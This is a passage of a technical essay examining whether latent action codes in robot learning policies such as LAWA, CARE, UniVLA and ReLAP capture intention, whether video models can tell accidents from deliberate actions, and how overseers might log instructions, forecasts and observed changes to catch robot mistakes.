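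### "Intention" as a forecast

*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the stronger word "intention", but defines it as "an operational term" for a predicted sequence of codes that guides the robot's commands. The codes come from video without instructions. Training makes each code help predict the next frame and draw a mask around the hand or gripper. A policy called LAWA then receives the current image and the instruction and predicts the coming codes and the commands together.

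LAWA succeeded on 80.8% of trials on a set of 24 simulated tasks, compared with 76.3% for a similar policy that makes no forecast while running. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the rates were 65.6% and 56.0%. Adding noise to the predicted codes cut success from 80.8% to 52.2%, and shuffling their order cut it to 56.4%. The policy clearly uses the forecast, but disrupting any useful forecast would lower success, whether or not it represented an aim. The masks added 0.8 to 1.5 points, which Li, Zheng and colleagues do not treat as proof of what the codes mean.

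When a benchmark changed the wording of the instructions, LAWA succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the policy without a forecast and 91.8% for one that predicted future images. This result fits poorly with reading the codes as intentions, because codes that captured the goal should have helped most when only the wording changed.

*CARE*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), comes closer to showing that codes identify a task. Its codes also come from the current image and the instruction. Given the first frame and nine codes, a classifier named the right task 84.2% of the time on LIBERO's Goal tasks, compared with 31.0% from the first frame alone. However, the codes may simply encode the task's name, taken from the instruction. With LAPA's codes, produced without any instruction, accuracy was 64.1%, which suggests that much of what identifies the task was visible in the movement.

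A robot's forecast can reasonably stand in for its plan, and an overseer could compare it with what happened. If LAWA forecast that the gripper would lift a plate, and the inverse model's code then showed a cup sliding away, the mismatch would suggest a mistake. *AWAM-0* (2026) similarly separates the part of the system that proposes an intent from the part that uses it to predict the task's outcome and physical risks. None of this works for a person in a video, because nobody recorded the person's forecast.

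### One push, three purposes

Suppose three clips each contain the same pair of frames, in which a hand slides a cup 5 cm across a worktop. In the first, the person is moving the cup to the sink. In the second, they knock the cup by accident while reaching for a plate. In the third, they push it aside to make room for a tray.

| What happened | Instruction for the clip | Code inferred from the two frames | Code forecast from the earlier frame and instruction |
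|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed on purpose | "Put the cup in the sink" | Hand and cup move | Hand and cup will probably move |
| Knocked by accident | "Pick up the plate" | The same | Hand will move towards the plate |
| Pushed to make room | "Put the tray on the worktop" | The same | Depends on whether people in the training video usually cleared a space |

UniVLA's finished inverse model receives no instruction, so its task-centred code is the same in all three cases, as is the code that LAWA's inverse model would compute. The instruction influenced what these codes record, but it can't add a difference that the frames lack. UniVLA's first-stage codes could differ because the inverse model received the instruction at that stage, but the policy doesn't learn from those codes.

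The forecasts in the last column can differ, but like *VLA-JEPA*'s codes, they don't record what happened. They also depend entirely on the instruction being correct. If the clip's label were "clear the worktop", an accidental knock would look like progress.

An instruction usually covers a whole clip, while a code covers a second or less. In a ten-second clip of someone taking a cup to the sink, ten of UniVLA's codes would share one instruction, even if the person spent three of those seconds scratching an ear or recovering from a stumble. Existing datasets also often had imprecise time boundaries and inconsistent descriptions of actions, so Nie and colleagues had to divide and label much of their footage again.

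The instruction "Put the cup in the sink" also leaves out what the person meant to avoid. They probably didn't want to spill the water or hit the glass beside the cup, but people seldom write such things down. A clip where the person moves the cup carefully and one where they spill water on the worktop can have the same instruction, so a method that rewards agreement with it has no basis for marking the spill as unwanted.

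Failed attempts are also a problem. If a hand reaches for the cup and misses, the instruction is still "pick up the cup", but the frames show a hand opening and closing, and a code learned from those frames describes the miss. Training data contains few such cases. UniVLA's fine-tuning on LIBERO excluded failed demonstrations, and Nikulin and colleagues used scripted experts. When nearly every attempt succeeds, the intended and actual movements coincide, and the data gives as little basis for separating them as it gave for separating a push from a spill that always followed it.

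### Can video show that something was an accident?

Accidents often look different from deliberate actions, so a sequence of codes might contain clues about intent even if a single code doesn't. For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected 20,338 clips from online compilations of people's failures. Workers marked the moment each action stopped going to plan. The researchers then trained networks to label one-second stretches as intentional, unintentional or the transition between them.

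Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. A classifier that received only the amount of motion reached 44.0%, and the best network reached 64.0%. The best network also located the start of the failure to within a second in 75.9% of clips, compared with 88.0% for a human annotator whose marks the researchers had held out. Always choosing the middle of the clip would have scored 53.1%, so the way the compilations were edited made this test easier. The networks had the most trouble with causes such as ice underfoot or a bird swooping in.

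These results suggest that codes could help detect accidents. A slip may even show up more clearly in the code than a practised reach, because it isn't predictable from the earlier frame. But the error rates would be a serious problem on ordinary footage, where accidents are rare. The best network labelled 67.4% of unintentional stretches correctly, but also labelled 27.6% of intentional ones as unintentional. If one stretch in a thousand were accidental, a million stretches would produce 674 correct alarms and about 276,000 false ones. Newer networks should do much better, and ordinary footage may be easier than clips chosen for their mishaps, but even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

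The labels have a limit that better networks can't remove, because the workers also had only the video and marked what looked accidental. Epstein and colleagues note that speed strongly affects such judgements. Sitting down slowly looks deliberate, while dropping suddenly into a chair looks like a fall. If someone pretended to stumble and knocked the cup over on purpose, the workers would probably label it "unintentional".

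*Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) added separate labels for what the person was trying to do and what happened instead. This is closer to what an overseer needs, because the labels can record both an attempted jump and a fall in the same clip. The clip must still include enough video before the failure to make the attempt recognisable.

More recent studies mostly test models on people's goals rather than on accidents. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, put 8,000 questions about real videos to 27 models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57.26% correctly, while people averaged 90.62%. In a smaller test, six of seven models usually recognised an object or event that a question depended on, but still often answered it wrong. The leading models in this comparison date from 2025, so the gap may be much smaller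 now. The questions in IntentQA are about why people in videos do things, and each has five possible answers. Even with the whole clip to watch, people choose the expected answer 78.49% of the time, according to *IntentVLM* (2026).

No published experiment seems to have tested whether latent action codes distinguish deliberate from accidental movement. One could run the failure clips through an inverse model and train a probe on the codes, with the amount of motion as a baseline. A fairer test would also include staged pairs, in which actors make nearly the same movement on purpose and by accident, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting sudden motion.

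### Supplying the goal at run time

The code may not need to contain a goal, because a robot's developers can give the goal to the policy separately. The code only has to describe movements well enough for the policy to learn which ones suit each instruction.

Praveen, Rouzbayani and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAP*, provide strong evidence that a policy doesn't need codes trained with language to follow instructions well. They learned codes from raw video with no instructions or commands, and introduced the instruction only when training the policy to predict those codes. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 97.9% of 2,000 trials on LIBERO, where UniVLA's best average was 95.2%. This doesn't show that leaving language out of the code is better, because the systems differ in many other ways, including *ReLAP*'s use of a wrist camera. Praveen and colleagues describe their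 codes as representing "observed visual dynamics". They also point out that several sequences of codes can suit the same image and instruction, so even a known goal doesn't determine the movement.

The reply is convincing for training robots, but the codes still don't record purpose. A robot's overseer usually has the instruction already and wants to know whether the robot is carrying it out and what else it is doing. For that, it seems better to log the instruction, the forecast and the observed change separately than to blend them into one code. If the instruction is "pick up the plate" and the observed change includes a sliding cup, the overseer can see the discrepancy. To decide whether the slide was a mistake, a harmless way to make room or something the robot should have avoided, the overseer needs information that may be missing from all three logs, such as a rule against touching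 the cup. With *ReLAP*, as with LAPA, the developers would also have to keep the inverse model running.
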